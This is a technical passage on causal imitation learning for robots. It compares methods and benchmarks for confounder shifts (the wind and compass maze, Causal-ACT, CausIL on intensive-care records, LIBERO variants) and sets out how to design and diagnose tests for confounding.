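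The experiments compared ACT with Causal-ACT, the researchers' modification of it. ACT is a network that plans 100 actions at a time from a camera image and the positions of the arm joints. Causal-ACT multiplies the features that ACT extracts from the image by a mask of zeros and ones, which switches some features off. The mask is random during training. Afterwards, the robot attempts the task with 50 different masks, a simple model estimates which features raise the score, and the best mask stays fixed from then on. Each success rate averages three trained networks, each tested for 50 episodes.

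| Method and test | Touched the cube | Lifted it | Completed the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, six cubes present | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Causal-ACT, six cubes present | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| ACT, cubes removed | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Causal-ACT, cubes removed | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The difference in completed transfers grew from 7 points to 59. By the sample-size formula from the junction example, an engineer would need about 220 episodes per method to detect the difference with the cubes present, and fewer than ten with the cubes gone. ACT could usually still find the red cube in the changed scene, but it often failed to lift it and then to hand it over. (The paper's prose gives Causal-ACT's changed result as 0.88, which matches its rate of touching the cube. Both of its tables give 0.82 for completed transfers.)

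The scores follow the same pattern as in the maze, but the cause is different. The cubes were visible to the camera, so no hidden confounder changed. They were also identical in every demonstration, so they could not predict which action the expert would take. The arm may have covered some of the cubes as it moved, which would have let the network use them as landmarks for the arm's position. If it didn't, the remaining explanation is that ACT had never seen an empty table. Chen and colleagues call the failure causal confusion, but the lack of overlap between the training and test scenes explains it at least as well.

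Their additional tests fit that reading. They retrained ACT on scenes with one to six randomly placed cubes of random colours, and varied how often each number of cubes appeared. No training scene had an empty table. The shares in the second column follow from the paper's sampling formula.

| ACT's training scenes | Share with all six cubes | Transfers completed, cubes removed |
|---|---|---|
| fixed cubes | 100% | 0.23 |
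| random cubes, always six | 100% | 0.34 |
| random cubes, strongly weighted towards six | 69% | 0.48 |
| random cubes, mildly weighted towards six | 49% | 0.61 |
| random cubes, every number equally likely | 17% | 0.91 |

As the training scenes came closer to an empty table, ACT matched and then outperformed Causal-ACT. Moving and recolouring the six cubes helped much less than using fewer of them.

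It is also uncertain how much of Causal-ACT's success comes from finding causes. With a random mask at test time it completed 48% of transfers, twice ACT's rate, so training with features missing was enough to make the network more robust. Choosing the mask accounts for the rest of the improvement. That choice relied on rewards from practice episodes, which ACT never received, and the paper does not state whether the six cubes were on the table during those episodes. If they had been removed, the method would have selected its mask under the test conditions.

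### When a hospital's measurements change

The shift in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* involves a hidden confounder. The expert's action depends on the current state S, which the imitator observes, and on a slightly earlier condition U, for which the imitator has only an imperfect measurement W. For example, a clinician may respond to how ill a patient really is, while the records contain a laboratory value from a device that needs calibration.

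The researchers compare two forms of behaviour cloning. One predicts the action from the current state alone, and the other also uses the measurement and the previous state. Their own method, CausIL, aims at a different rule. It asks which action the expert would most often take if someone set the state to s without affecting U:

π(s) = the action a with the largest value of Σᵤ P(U = u) × [expert takes a when S = s and U = u],

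where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

The recordings don't include U, so CausIL uses two clues to it, the measurement and the previous state. For each action and state, CausIL finds a weight for each possible reading of the measurement. The weights must satisfy a condition for every possible previous state: their average over the readings that accompanied that previous state must equal how often the expert took the action after it. Averaging the same weights over all the readings in the data gives the required probability. This works only if both clues are informative enough to distinguish the different values of U. The finished policy needs neither clue, since it acts on the current state alone.

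An example from the paper's appendix, with simple numbers filled in, shows what each rule is sensitive to. Let U follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and let S and W each equal U plus independent noise of variance 1. The expert intervenes when S + U is at least 1. The three methods then learn these rules:

- cloning from the state intervenes when S ≥ 2/3;
- cloning from the state and the measurement intervenes when 4S + W ≥ 3;
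- CausIL intervenes when S ≥ 1.

The expert would leave alone a patient with S = 0.5 and U = 0.2. If the measurement is accurate, all three rules agree with the expert. In a new hospital whose device reads 1.5 too high, W becomes 1.7, and the rule that uses the measurement recommends intervening. The other two rules do not use W, so their recommendations stay the same. But cloning from the state treats a high S as evidence of a high U, so its threshold of 2/3 is no longer correct if the relationship between S and U changes.

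The published simulations are consistent with this analysis. The researchers trained on 100 to 1,000 decisions and tested on 1,000, first without a shift and then with each type of shift. When the measurement process changed, error clearly rose for cloning with the measurement. When the dynamics linking U to the state changed, cloning from the state alone got worse. CausIL's error stayed roughly constant in both cases. The plots are stronger evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

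For a more realistic test, the researchers used hourly records of intensive-care patients from a public dataset. The state consisted of five vital signs, including heart rate and blood pressure, and the hidden variable was blood lactate, which doctors usually learn with a delay. The dataset does not record treatments, so a programmed expert chose among three levels of support. One test group had longer stays and more patients with high lactate, and a further test also changed the measurement noise. Both forms of cloning made more errors in the different population, and cloning with the measurement got much worse when the noise changed.

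The change in lactate levels is closer to a confounder shift than the change of device, which is not one because it leaves P(U) the same. CausIL has the least protection against confounder shifts because P(U) appears in its formula. In the example with the bell curve, suppose patients become sicker on average and the mean of U rises from 0 to 0.5. CausIL's correct threshold would fall from 1 to 0.5, but a policy trained on the old patients would keep using 1. The paper proves only that the probability of each action cannot change by more than the total change in P(U), so the best action stays the same where the expert clearly favoured one action. CausIL's stability in the intensive-care test is encouraging, but its theory does not guarantee it.

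Removing the misleading sensor was enough in the maze, but in the intensive-care study, cloning without the measurement still failed under some shifts because the state itself carried information about the hidden variable. Every score in the study measures agreement with a programmed expert on recorded states, so no policy acted on a patient or encountered the results of its own actions. The intensive-care results therefore show the gap opening in held-out action error. Of these three experiments, only the maze showed a shift in a hidden confounder causing policies to fail in closed-loop rollouts.

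## How should a confounder-shift test be built?

The maze experiment showed that imitators can fail when the wind changes, but it compared only two wind distributions, and the size of the difference between them was not reported. An engineer deciding whether to deploy a robot needs to know which hidden variables to vary, how far to vary them, and what to compare the scores with.

### Which hidden variables to test

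Three questions help to produce a list of candidates:

- What did the expert perceive that the imitator cannot?
- What moves each of the imitator's sensors, apart from the quantity it measures?
- Which unrecorded conditions affect the outcome?

A variable that answers more than one question is a possible confounder. In the maze, the wind answers the last two.

Tagor and colleagues name friction and payload alongside wind as hidden conditions whose distribution may change. Payload could cause the same kind of failure as wind. Suppose a delivery robot has no record of the weight it carries. Its motors draw more current when it climbs a slope or carries a heavy load. The expert could see the slope and braked later uphill, where the robot stops quickly. An imitator trained mostly on light loads may learn to brake late whenever the current is high. If heavy loads become common, high current will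 often come with a long stopping distance, and the robot will brake too late. A test for this robot should vary how often it carries a heavy load.

The engineer can skip any variable that will behave at deployment as it did during the recordings.

### Choosing a range and reporting the whole of it

The engineer should base the test range on conditions where the robot will work, and write it down before seeing any results. Suppose weather records show that wind at the junction blows between 10% and 60% of the time, depending on the season. The table gives the success rates across that range, calculated from the junction's probabilities, and includes the reversed policy, which always does the opposite of the compass follower.

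| Policy | Wind 10% of the time | Wind 35% | Wind 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.800 | 0.717 | 0.633 |
| Sheltered policy | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Reversed policy | 0.875 | 0.771 | 0.667 |
| Stochastic compass user | 0.783 | 0.680 | 0.578 |
| Compass follower | 0.775 | 0.629 | 0.483 |

Because each policy's scores lie on a straight line, the middle column is also its average over the range. Ranking the imitators by that average would put the reversed policy first. But its worst score is 0.667, while the sheltered policy never scores below 0.750. The reversed policy outscores the sheltered one only when the wind blows less than 40% of the time. The average doesn't show where the ranking changes, so the engineer should report the score at every setting as well as the worst case.

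The same reasoning covers a hidden variable with more than two values. If Vᵤ is the policy's success rate when the variable has the value u, then

V(P) = Σᵤ P(U = u) × Vᵤ.

If the engineer states the range as upper and lower limits on each probability, the worst case puts as much probability as the limits allow on the values with the lowest Vᵤ. Testing the extremes is then enough to find this case. Intermediate settings are still worth running to check whether the scores lie on a line, which they may not if the variable changes during an episode.

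### Change the wind and leave the compass alone

For each setting, the tester draws the wind from the new distribution, keeps the trained policy frozen, and lets the simulator compute everything else as before. The same gust has to push the robot, affect the outcome and deflect the needle. Reusing the same starting positions and random seeds at every setting removes some of the chance variation between scores.

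At the junction, scrambling the compass instead of changing the weather would hide the policy's failure. The policy fails because the needle's errors coincide with the weather that blocks the exposed route, and scrambling the needle removes that coincidence. Suppose a coin flip replaces the needle in the training wind. The compass follower now chooses its route at random, whatever the weather, and each route succeeds three times in four. Its score rises from 0.688 to 0.750, so the engineer would conclude that a faulty compass does no harm. With the needle intact and wind three-quarters of the time, the score falls to 0.396.

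Making each gust deflect the needle further is also a different test, and its results do not belong on the same curve.

### Splitting ordinary results by the confounder

If someone has logged the wind, the engineer may not need to change it at all. Rollouts in the training weather include both calm and windy runs, and the engineer can score the two groups separately. At the junction, the stochastic compass user succeeds in 0.824 of calm runs and 0.414 of windy ones, and those two numbers give its value at every wind probability s:

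V(s) = 0.824 (1 − s) + 0.414 s.

Without a record of the wind in each episode, this policy's success rate at deployment could have been anywhere from 0.24 to 0.91. Logging wind over 1,000 episodes in the training weather, about 250 of them windy, would narrow that to an estimate of 0.52 with a 95% margin of about 0.05. Tagor and colleagues' claim that in-distribution evaluation cannot reveal confounding therefore applies at most to averages over an unlogged confounder.

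An anemometer beside the test site can measure the wind, so the robot does not need to sense it. The engineer can sometimes avoid rollouts too, by checking each policy's predictions against the expert's route on held-out demonstrations. The compass follower predicts the route correctly in every calm run and in none of the windy ones, while the sheltered policy is right two-thirds of the time in both. This would show that the compass follower depends on something the wind disturbs, but not how much the wind affects its success.

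On physical robots, the experimenter sometimes sets the hidden variable by hand. *Video Replanning via Latent Embedding Refinement and Rejection-Based Sampling* (2025) describes four tasks in which the robot cannot see a property that matters: which way a door opens, how much a block slides, where a bar's centre of mass lies, or how heavy a ball is. In the ball task, the experimenter chooses a ball weighing between 2 and 89 grams at the start of each trial. Experimenters running such trials can record each trial's hidden value and later split the results by it without running more trials.

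A split predicts performance elsewhere only if its groups do not differ in some other way that affects performance. If windy days at the test site are usually wet, the score on windy days includes the effect of rain, so it will poorly predict performance at a site where windy days are dry.

### Rare values, new values and changing winds

Splitting gives an imprecise score when a value is rare. If the wind blows in 1% of runs, 1,000 episodes will contain about ten windy ones, and the stochastic compass user's windy score will have a margin of error of about plus or minus 30 percentage points. A tester who can control the wind should run as many windy episodes as calm ones, then weight the two scores by whatever wind probability they are interested in.

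If a value never occurred in the recordings, the tester can't obtain it by splitting the data and has to create it. A failure may then have a cause other than confounding. For example, a policy that has never experienced a storm may fail because it has never been pushed so hard, even if it ignores the compass. The tester should therefore report results for new values separately from results for values that only became more common.

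Variables that change during an episode cause a subtler problem. Suppose an episode contains n independent gusts, each windy with probability s, and vₖ is the policy's success rate in episodes with exactly k windy gusts. Then

V(s) = Σₖ (n choose k) sᵏ (1 − s)ⁿ⁻ᵏ vₖ, for k from 0 to n,

which is usually a curve. For example, suppose the compass follower has to get through two junctions, each with its own weather. It succeeds in 69% of entirely calm episodes and 6% of entirely windy ones. A straight line between those figures predicts 22% when the wind blows three-quarters of the time, but the true rate is 16%, because the line leaves out the mixed episodes.

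When each episode includes many gusts, the log may contain no episodes that resemble deployment. In one version of the ant maze, the wind refreshes every five steps, so a successful run of 300 steps includes 60 gusts. If the gusts were independent and windy a quarter of the time, an episode would contain about 15 windy gusts and rarely more than 25. At a site where the wind blows three-quarters of the time, it would contain about 45. The engineer could still compare the robot's progress during calm and windy gusts, which might give an early warning. But to estimate the success rate, they would need to run the maze in the new wind.

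### Controls

The expert should be run at every setting, because a shift can make the task harder for any policy. As wind rises from 10% to 60%, the compass follower's success rate falls by 29 percentage points, but the expert's also falls by 17. Without the expert's scores, an engineer might attribute the whole decline to the compass.

An imitator can outperform the expert. Tagor and colleagues describe their expert as an upper bound on what an imitator can achieve, yet one of their causal variants beat it in the medium ant maze. They suggest that the algorithm became slightly more robust by learning to average over the disturbances. At the junction, the sheltered policy beats the expert whenever the wind blows more than a quarter of the time, because the expert still follows a rule suited to the earlier weather. Engineers should therefore report raw success rates alongside any comparison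 with the expert.

The test also needs a setting in which the suspect sensor is accurate. Otherwise it rewards policies for ignoring the sensor, whether or not its readings are good. Tagor and colleagues came close to such a control in additional maze runs, where they reduced how far the wind diverts the needle. The table gives success rates in the medium ant maze after the shift, with the causal variant first and the plain version second.

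| Diversion of the needle | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | SQIL | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 80.6 / 47.7 | 76.6 / 80.5 | 86.5 / 80.2 | 82.5 / 80.7 |
| 50% | 81.1 / 30.6 | 83.4 / 40.0 | 87.8 / 0.0 | 83.4 / 0.0 |
| 85% | 81.6 / 0.0 | 79.5 / 38.4 | 82.6 / 0.0 | 84.6 / 0.0 |

With the needle at 15%, three of the four plain imitators did about as well as their causal variants, so using the compass did them little harm. Plain GAIL scored four points higher than causal GAIL, but that is weak evidence of a benefit because the difference could be noise. The causal variants are a useful control for measuring this noise because they never see the compass, so their scores should be the same at all four strengths, including the full one. Causal GAIL's score still ranged from 74% to 83%.

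Imitators often failed in the large maze even when the compass was only mildly distorted. With the needle at 15%, the best plain imitator reached the goal in 21% of episodes and the best causal variant in 52%. Tagor and colleagues attribute this to small errors at each step that compound over the longer route. They did not test a perfectly accurate compass, so the experiment does not measure how much performance an imitator would lose by ignoring one.

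Finally, the engineer should keep some shifts out of model selection. If they choose among checkpoints, algorithms or input sets by their scores under a shift, the winner's score on that shift will be too optimistic. The mask in Causal-ACT, the method used on the two-armed robot, may have been chosen this way.

Holding out another setting of the same variable may not be enough. At the junction, a policy's performance is linear in the wind probability, so its results at any two probabilities determine its results at all the others. Tuning a policy at 10% and 60% therefore also tunes it at 35%. It is better to hold out a different hidden variable, or a value that played no part in development, such as wind from a new direction.

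### How CILBench is put together

Building all this from scratch takes work, and one benchmark supplies many of the parts. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, in *CILBench*, take existing tasks from OGBench and wrap each one in a structural causal model. The benchmark is a work in progress, and its first version covers only the ant mazes. At each step t, four functions determine what happens:

- next physical state ← physics simulator (current state, action Xₜ, wind Uₜ)
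- Uₜ₊₁ ← f_U (Uₜ, fresh randomness)
- Wₜ ← f_W (orientation Oₜ, wind Uₜ, sensor noise)
- Y ← f_Y (final position, every wind in the episode)

The wind is a pair of numbers giving its direction and strength across the floor. The compass function mixes the robot's heading with the wind's direction and adds random noise. The outcome function rewards reaching the goal and subtracts a penalty that depends on the wind's strength and the remaining distance. The wind is an input to three functions besides its own, as a confounder-shift test requires, and a tester can change f_U without changing the others.

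The software records demonstrations with see(), which runs the expert, and tests a trained policy with do(), which gives the policy control. The do() command corresponds to do(π) in the notation of causal models. The software also extracts the causal diagram from the environment and uses it to determine which inputs a causal variant may use. In the first experiments, each policy ran for 1,000 episodes with fixed seeds. In the medium maze, plain behaviour cloning and plain GAIL never reached the goal, while causal GAIL succeeded in 47% of episodes, causal cloning in 67% and the expert in 89%.

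The tester has to change the confounder's distribution separately, because switching from see() to do() only replaces the expert with the policy. If the wind's distribution stays the same, the evaluation is still in-distribution. Tagor and colleagues mention that the compass is at risk of a shift between one copy of the environment and another, but they don't say how large the shift is, and they report one score per policy instead of a curve. The software could probably produce a curve, since the simulator generates the wind itself.

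Tagor and colleagues require a confounder to be strong enough to visibly degrade ordinary imitators' performance, while leaving the expert's behaviour recoverable from what the imitator can observe. These rules are sensible for a benchmark that compares algorithms, because a weak confounder would not reveal differences between them. But they also guarantee that plain methods do badly and that causal variants have a chance. The paper lists as limitations that the confounders are hand-designed and that the rules generating them do not change over time.

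### What the robot benchmarks change

Several recent benchmarks test robot policies under changed conditions, but few of the changes resemble a confounder shift. Most build on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. The policies are vision-language-action models, which convert camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard LIBERO test uses the same instructions, objects and backgrounds as the training data, and moves the objects only very slightly.

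Zhou and colleagues changed the objects, their positions, the instructions, the goals and the surroundings. Models that scored above 90% on the standard test scored close to zero when the objects' positions or the goals changed. Two of the three models stopped succeeding once the target was more than 0.2 distance units from its usual place, and the third kept succeeding until about 0.4. The robots often reached for the object's old position even when it was no longer there.

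*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested ten models while varying seven factors. One of them, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 97% of episodes under the original conditions, 92% with new backgrounds and 37% when the arm started in a different pose. Newer systems do better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on the same benchmark, compared with 98.2% under the original conditions. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% across 10,030 variants for a model with no additional training, compared with 96.8% on standard LIBERO. Developers have known the seven factors since 2025, so part of the improvement may come from designing for them.

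*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models under 22 changes, each at three strengths. It kept every task's goal and success check the same, and matched each changed episode to an unchanged one with the same task and seed. The table sorts the changes in these benchmarks by what they affect.

| Change | Tested by | What it reaches | Is it a confounder shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
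| lighting, background, blur, image noise | Fei and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | the camera image | no, only the appearance changes |
| object positions, the arm's starting pose | Zhou and colleagues; Fei and colleagues | the image and the movements needed | no, the policy can observe the change |
| noise in the reported position of the robot's hand | Chen and colleagues | one sensor | no, the noise has no link to the outcome |
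| how objects move | Chen and colleagues | the outcome | partly: hidden, but no proxy signal |
| wind in the ant maze | Tagor and colleagues | the compass and the outcome | yes |

*RoboAda* (2026) scales each object's mass and inertia without changing its appearance. With heavier objects, five existing policies succeeded in 59% of episodes on average, and in 49% on a set of tasks that all involve lifting an object into a basket. Across all the physical shifts in the paper, the average was 28%. Mass is a plausible hidden variable, but these results show the effect of changed dynamics rather than confounding. Each object presumably has one fixed weight in the standard recordings, so the policies could not have learned a misleading clue to it.

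The same limitation applies to all the LIBERO benchmarks. They test policies trained on recordings in which no hidden variable influenced both a sensor and the outcome, so a shift can expose little confounding. Scrambling one sensor at test time repeats the coin-flip test of the compass. A confounder-shift test needs demonstrations that contain a confounder. For example, a tester could add a loose joint that sometimes biases the reported position of the robot's hand and also makes its grip slip. They would record an expert that can sense the hand's true position, train the imitators on the biased reading, and then test them after changing how often the joint is loose.

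Chen and colleagues' benchmark results show that an average can hide near-total failure under particular changes. OpenVLA-OFT kept 53% of its normal success rate across all 22 changes, but only 0.4% when the instruction contained distracting text. Under motion blur, it kept 61% at the mildest strength, 29% at the middle one and 2% at the strongest. The overall average also depends on how many changes of each type the designers included. Ten of the 22 affect vision and two affect the environment, so vision counts five times as much as the environment.

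Fei and colleagues' results are a good reason to include the accurate-sensor control. Rewording the instructions did relatively little harm to most of the models they tested, which could be mistaken for robustness. But when they deleted the instruction altogether, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of the four sets of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the original object. A policy can have a flat curve because it handles a signal well or because it ignores the signal, and we can only distinguish the two in a setting where the signal is correct and necessary.

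### Is the choice of shift arbitrary?

A sceptic could object that a determined tester can break almost any policy by choosing the right shift, so a poor score reflects the tester's choice and not the policy. Even the sheltered policy would fail if a landslide blocked its route.

The landslide changes how the environment works, so it is outside a test that varies only P(U). The deployment site limits the range of conditions the test needs to cover. A robot that works indoors does not need to withstand wind, so failure in a gale would be no reason to reject it. In-distribution evaluation also involves a choice of conditions, because it tests the policy in whatever weather occurred while the expert was recording. An engineer seldom has a reason to think that this weather is more representative than the range in the site's records.

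The exact wind probability often doesn't affect which policy to choose. The sheltered policy beats the compass follower at every wind probability above one-seventh, so two engineers who expect wind 30% and 70% of the time should both prefer the sheltered policy. But the lines for the sheltered and reversed policies cross at 40%, so the engineers could reasonably disagree about which of those two to use. A published curve lets each of them apply their own forecast.

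The objection is stronger against benchmark scores. If designers strengthen a confounder until ordinary methods fail, or average over 22 changes that won't occur equally at any particular site, how far scores drop depends partly on their choices. Such a score can show that a type of failure is possible and which algorithms resist it better. To predict how often a robot will fail at a particular site, an engineer needs an estimate of P(U) there.

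## How can an evaluator tell that confounding caused the failure?

Suppose an imitator's success rate drops when the wind picks up. The wind may have made the maze harder for any robot, or pushed this one into places the expert never visited. Small errors may have built up over a long route, as they can in any weather. Or the policy may be steering by a compass whose readings no longer indicate what they did before. These causes need different remedies, and an evaluator cannot tell them apart from the success rate alone.

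### Turning the needle by hand

The most direct check is to change only the compass reading and see whether the policy acts differently. In causal notation, the evaluator compares the policy's action under do(W = 0) with its action under do(W = 1). This requires no change in P(U) and, for a single decision, no rollout.

At the junction, flipping the compass always flips the compass follower's route. For the stochastic compass user, setting the needle to 0 gives a 2/5 chance of taking the sheltered route, and setting it to 1 gives a 6/7 chance. The sheltered policy and the compass-free copy behave the same either way. (These probabilities, and the success rates below for altered needles, separated winds and a different expert, are new calculations from the junction example. Tagor and colleagues do not report them.)

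Ordinary recordings cannot replace this test. The stochastic compass user takes each route in the expert's recorded proportions, so logs of the goal side, the needle and the action would look the same for both. Turning the needle by hand changes the stochastic compass user's behaviour but not the expert's, because the expert still takes whichever route it is facing.

An evaluator can therefore usefully run the test on the expert too. De Haan and colleagues note that switching the dashboard light on or off by hand and watching the driver would show that the light does not affect the driver's braking. If the imitator responds to the needle and the expert does not, the imitator relies on something the expert ignored. If both respond, the expert may have been reading the compass, and the imitator may be right to copy that response.

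The maze needs more care because the actions are continuous and the policy may receive several past readings. An evaluator could pause the simulator at many points, rotate the compass reading through a range of angles and measure how much the joint torques change. If the policy receives ten steps of history, all ten readings should rotate together. Otherwise the test measures the response to a sudden jump in the reading. The angles should also be ones that some wind could have produced at that spot, since a strong reaction to an impossible reading may only mean that the input was unfamiliar.

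### Why reward can point the wrong way

A policy can depend on the compass even if scrambling the readings doesn't lower its success rate. In the training wind at the junction, replacing each reading with a coin flip raises the compass follower's success rate from 0.688 to 0.750, because it breaks the link between the policy's choices and the wind. Reversing every reading raises it further, to 0.813. An evaluator who looked only at reward might conclude that the policy doesn't use the compass, or that it works better with a broken one.

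A fall in reward would not establish confounding either, because a robot that navigates well by an accurate compass will also get lost when someone scrambles the compass.

The needle test shows whether a policy relies on the needle, but not whether that reliance hurts its performance. The compass follower always responds to the needle in the same way, yet it does better than the sheltered policy if the weather is always calm and much worse if it is always windy. To find out whether the reliance does harm, the evaluator has to change how often the wind blows, or group existing runs by the wind recorded in a log.

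### Separating what the wind does

The wind at the junction blocks the exposed route and deflects the needle. In a simulator, an evaluator can switch off each effect separately. The table gives success rates when the wind blows three-quarters of the time. In the row for separate gusts, one wind blocks the route and an independent wind, blowing equally often, deflects the needle.

| What the wind affects | Compass follower | Compass-free copy |
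|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| the route only | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| the needle only | 0.896 | 0.833 |
| both, through separate gusts | 0.458 | 0.583 |
| both, through the same gusts | 0.396 | 0.583 |

Blocking the route lowers both policies' success rates by 25 percentage points, so the compass does not explain that part of the decline. Deflecting the needle alone makes the compass follower more successful, because it sends the robot down the exposed route more often while that route is always open. An evaluator who tested the two effects separately would have no reason to suspect the compass. The compass follower falls behind the compass-free copy, by 19 points, only when both effects operate together.

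The separate gusts show where those 19 points come from. About 12 occur because the needle is now wrong so often that the policy takes the exposed route in seven runs out of twelve, compared with four for the copy. The other 6 occur because the needle's errors coincide with the gusts that block the route, which happens only when the two effects share a cause.

The same 6-point gap appears in the training wind, where the compass follower succeeds 75% of the time with separate gusts and 69% with shared ones. An evaluator who controls the simulator could therefore find evidence of a shared cause without changing how often the wind blows. They could not tell from this comparison how much further the success rate will fall when the wind blows more often.

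In the maze, Tagor and colleagues varied the confounding strength by changing only the wind's effect on the needle, so harder walking conditions cannot explain the plain imitators' losses at higher strengths. This evaluation isolates the policy's response to the needle slightly less cleanly than the junction calculation does, because the researchers presumably retrained the imitators at each strength.

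The order in which the plain algorithms failed is also informative. In the medium maze, SQIL and IQ-Learn failed first as the distortion grew, then behaviour cloning and finally GAIL. Tagor and colleagues suggest that the order reflects how directly each algorithm learns the misleading association. Cloning learns it at each observation, and SQIL and IQ-Learn also carry it back through their estimates of long-run value. GAIL does not directly fit the expert's action to each observation. Their explanation is plausible, but GAIL's extra practice could also explain why it lasted longest.

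On a physical robot, the evaluator might be able to create the "route only" condition without a simulator by shielding the compass from the wind while leaving the robot exposed.

### What a matched pair isolates

Another way to test the compass is to train two policies that differ only in whether they receive it, like Tagor and colleagues' plain and causal variants. If the plain policy, which receives the compass, does much worse across several training runs, access to the compass is the likely reason. Removing an input also makes the network's input smaller, which can spoil the comparison. De Haan and colleagues avoided this on MountainCar and Hopper by replacing the suspect input with random noise.

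A matched pair of policies, one with an input and one without, shows that the input does harm but not why. The driving policies with and without a view of the dashboard are one such pair, and their failure involves no hidden variable. To tell whether a hidden variable is involved, the evaluator needs rollouts in the training conditions. The policy that brakes only when the brake light is on fails even in those conditions, because its own actions change the signal, whereas a policy misled by a shift in the wind may score well until the wind changes.

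The difference within a pair also doesn't measure the amount of confounding. At the junction, the compass follower's counterpart is the sheltered policy, which is immune to wind because the expert usually faced the sheltered route. Suppose the expert had instead faced the exposed route two times in three, with everything else the same. A deterministic clone without the compass would then always take the exposed route, and its success rate would fall from 0.750 in the training wind to 0.250 at deployment. A clone with the compass would still follow the compass, and its success rate would fall only from 0.813 to 0.604.

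The compass is still a collider in this version, but the clone that uses it now does better than the one that doesn't. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees only that a compass-free clone will perform as well as the expert if it reproduces the expert's action *probabilities*. Such a clone would fall from 0.750 to 0.417, exactly as the expert would. An evaluator should therefore compare both clones in a pair with the expert as well as with each other.

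### A policy that drifts without a compass

The causal variant of behaviour cloning drifts off course in the large ant maze, but it never receives the compass, so the compass cannot be the cause. Tagor and colleagues call this "purely a non-overlap failure".

The success rates roughly fit that explanation. Causal cloning succeeded 89% as often as the expert in the medium maze, where its successful runs averaged 318 steps, and 71% as often in the large maze, where they averaged 683. If the policy had a constant chance of going off course at each step, 89% over the shorter distance would become about 78% over the longer one. The actual 71% is somewhat lower, perhaps because the large maze has harder turns or because one error makes the next more likely.

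"Purely" is still a little too strong, because the missing orientation may also contribute to the drift. Causal cloning's score in the training wind would help, since accumulated errors should appear there too, but the published learning curves don't include cloning.

An evaluator could also put the drifting robot back on the expert's path and let it continue. If it then walks normally for a while, the policy can handle familiar places but fails in unfamiliar ones. If it immediately turns the wrong way, on ground the expert covered many times, the evaluator should look for a misleading or missing input. A higher failure rate on longer routes does not rule out confounding, because the plain imitators with a mildly distorted compass also did much worse in the large maze.

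### Searching for the relevant inputs

Turning a needle or training a matched pair requires the evaluator to suspect a particular input. De Haan and colleagues propose a way to search all the inputs. They represent each hypothesis about what the expert responds to as a mask over the inputs. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ masks, or 16,384 for the 14 inputs in their version of Hopper. They train a single network on randomly chosen masks instead of a separate policy for each one. The network receives the mask along with the inputs it keeps, so it can act on any subset.

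They then use one of two kinds of intervention to choose a mask. The first asks the expert for help:

1. Run policies with different random masks and record the situations they reach.
2. Pick the situations in which the masked policies disagree most.
3. Ask the expert what to do in those situations.
4. Favour masks whose policies agree with the expert's answers.

The second version needs no further contact with the expert. It runs a policy with one mask for a whole episode, records the total reward, and repeats with other masks, increasingly choosing those that seem promising. In both versions, a linear model estimates how much each input helps or hurts, so the search only has to estimate one weight per input instead of scoring thousands of masks separately.

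On MountainCar and Hopper, both versions found the correct inputs and rejected the previous action. With episode reward, the policies performed almost as well after tens of episodes as policies trained without the misleading input. With expert queries, they closed only part of that gap, but they needed far fewer queries than DAgger, which took hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to earn similar rewards. In one MountainCar comparison, de Haan and colleagues gave their method only 20 queries or 30 episodes.

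This method requires separable inputs. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs with a random rotation, the average reward after 20 queries fell from −140 to −165. For the Atari games, they trained a network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers that represent different features as separately as possible. Searching by reward then matched the performance of the policy without the misleading symbol on Pong and UpNDown, and improved on the confounded policy in Enduro. Expert queries did not help on Atari, and the researchers suggest that agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for earning reward.

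### Would the search reject the compass?

The search could detect the problem in these experiments because the policy's own actions change the signal. But at the junction, the imitator's actions don't change the relation between the needle and the expert's orientation.

If the search queried the expert in the training wind, it would favour the compass follower, just as held-out accuracy does. The compass follower and the sheltered policy disagree only when the needle reads 0, so the search would query those cases. Three times in five, the expert would be facing the exposed route and would answer "exposed". To get a different result, someone would have to set the needle by hand rather than ask about naturally occurring readings.

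Searching by reward would do better in principle, because the compass follower succeeds 6 percentage points less often than the sheltered policy. But detecting that difference reliably takes about 800 episodes per policy, rather than tens. If the expert had usually faced the exposed route, as in the altered example above, the search would select the compass follower even with unlimited episodes.

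### Randomising the starting state

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proposes a search that needs no reward and no further answers from the expert. The experimenter sets each episode's starting state at random, such as a cart's position and the angle of the pole balanced on it, and then records the expert.

The method compares the variables that describe the starting state, the features of the first observation, and the expert's actions over the next few steps. It keeps a feature if at least one state variable is statistically related both to that feature and to one of those actions. Otherwise it masks the feature throughout the episode. The method uses the start of the episode because later observations and actions share so much history that almost all of them are correlated. Randomising the starting state also removes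 any common cause that would normally influence both that state and an irrelevant feature.

The guarantees require the causal structure to stay the same over time, and the expert to respond only to information that comes from the physical state, within a fixed number of steps. The probability distributions must also vary smoothly enough for the statistical test to work. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that under these conditions, and with enough demonstrations, the method almost surely won't mask a feature that influences the expert. They also prove that randomising the start never prevents the method from finding a correct mask, and in some systems makes it possible to find one.

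They tested the method on two simulated systems controlled from images. In CartPole, a square in the corner of the image turned green or red to show the expert's previous action. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm, the position of a red dot showed the two previous torques. They compared their method with plain cloning and with cloning on images with the signal manually covered. Over five runs on each system, the method performed much better than plain cloning. It came close to manual covering on CartPole but fell short of it on Reacher, probably because the network that compressed the images had not fully separated the dot from useful features.

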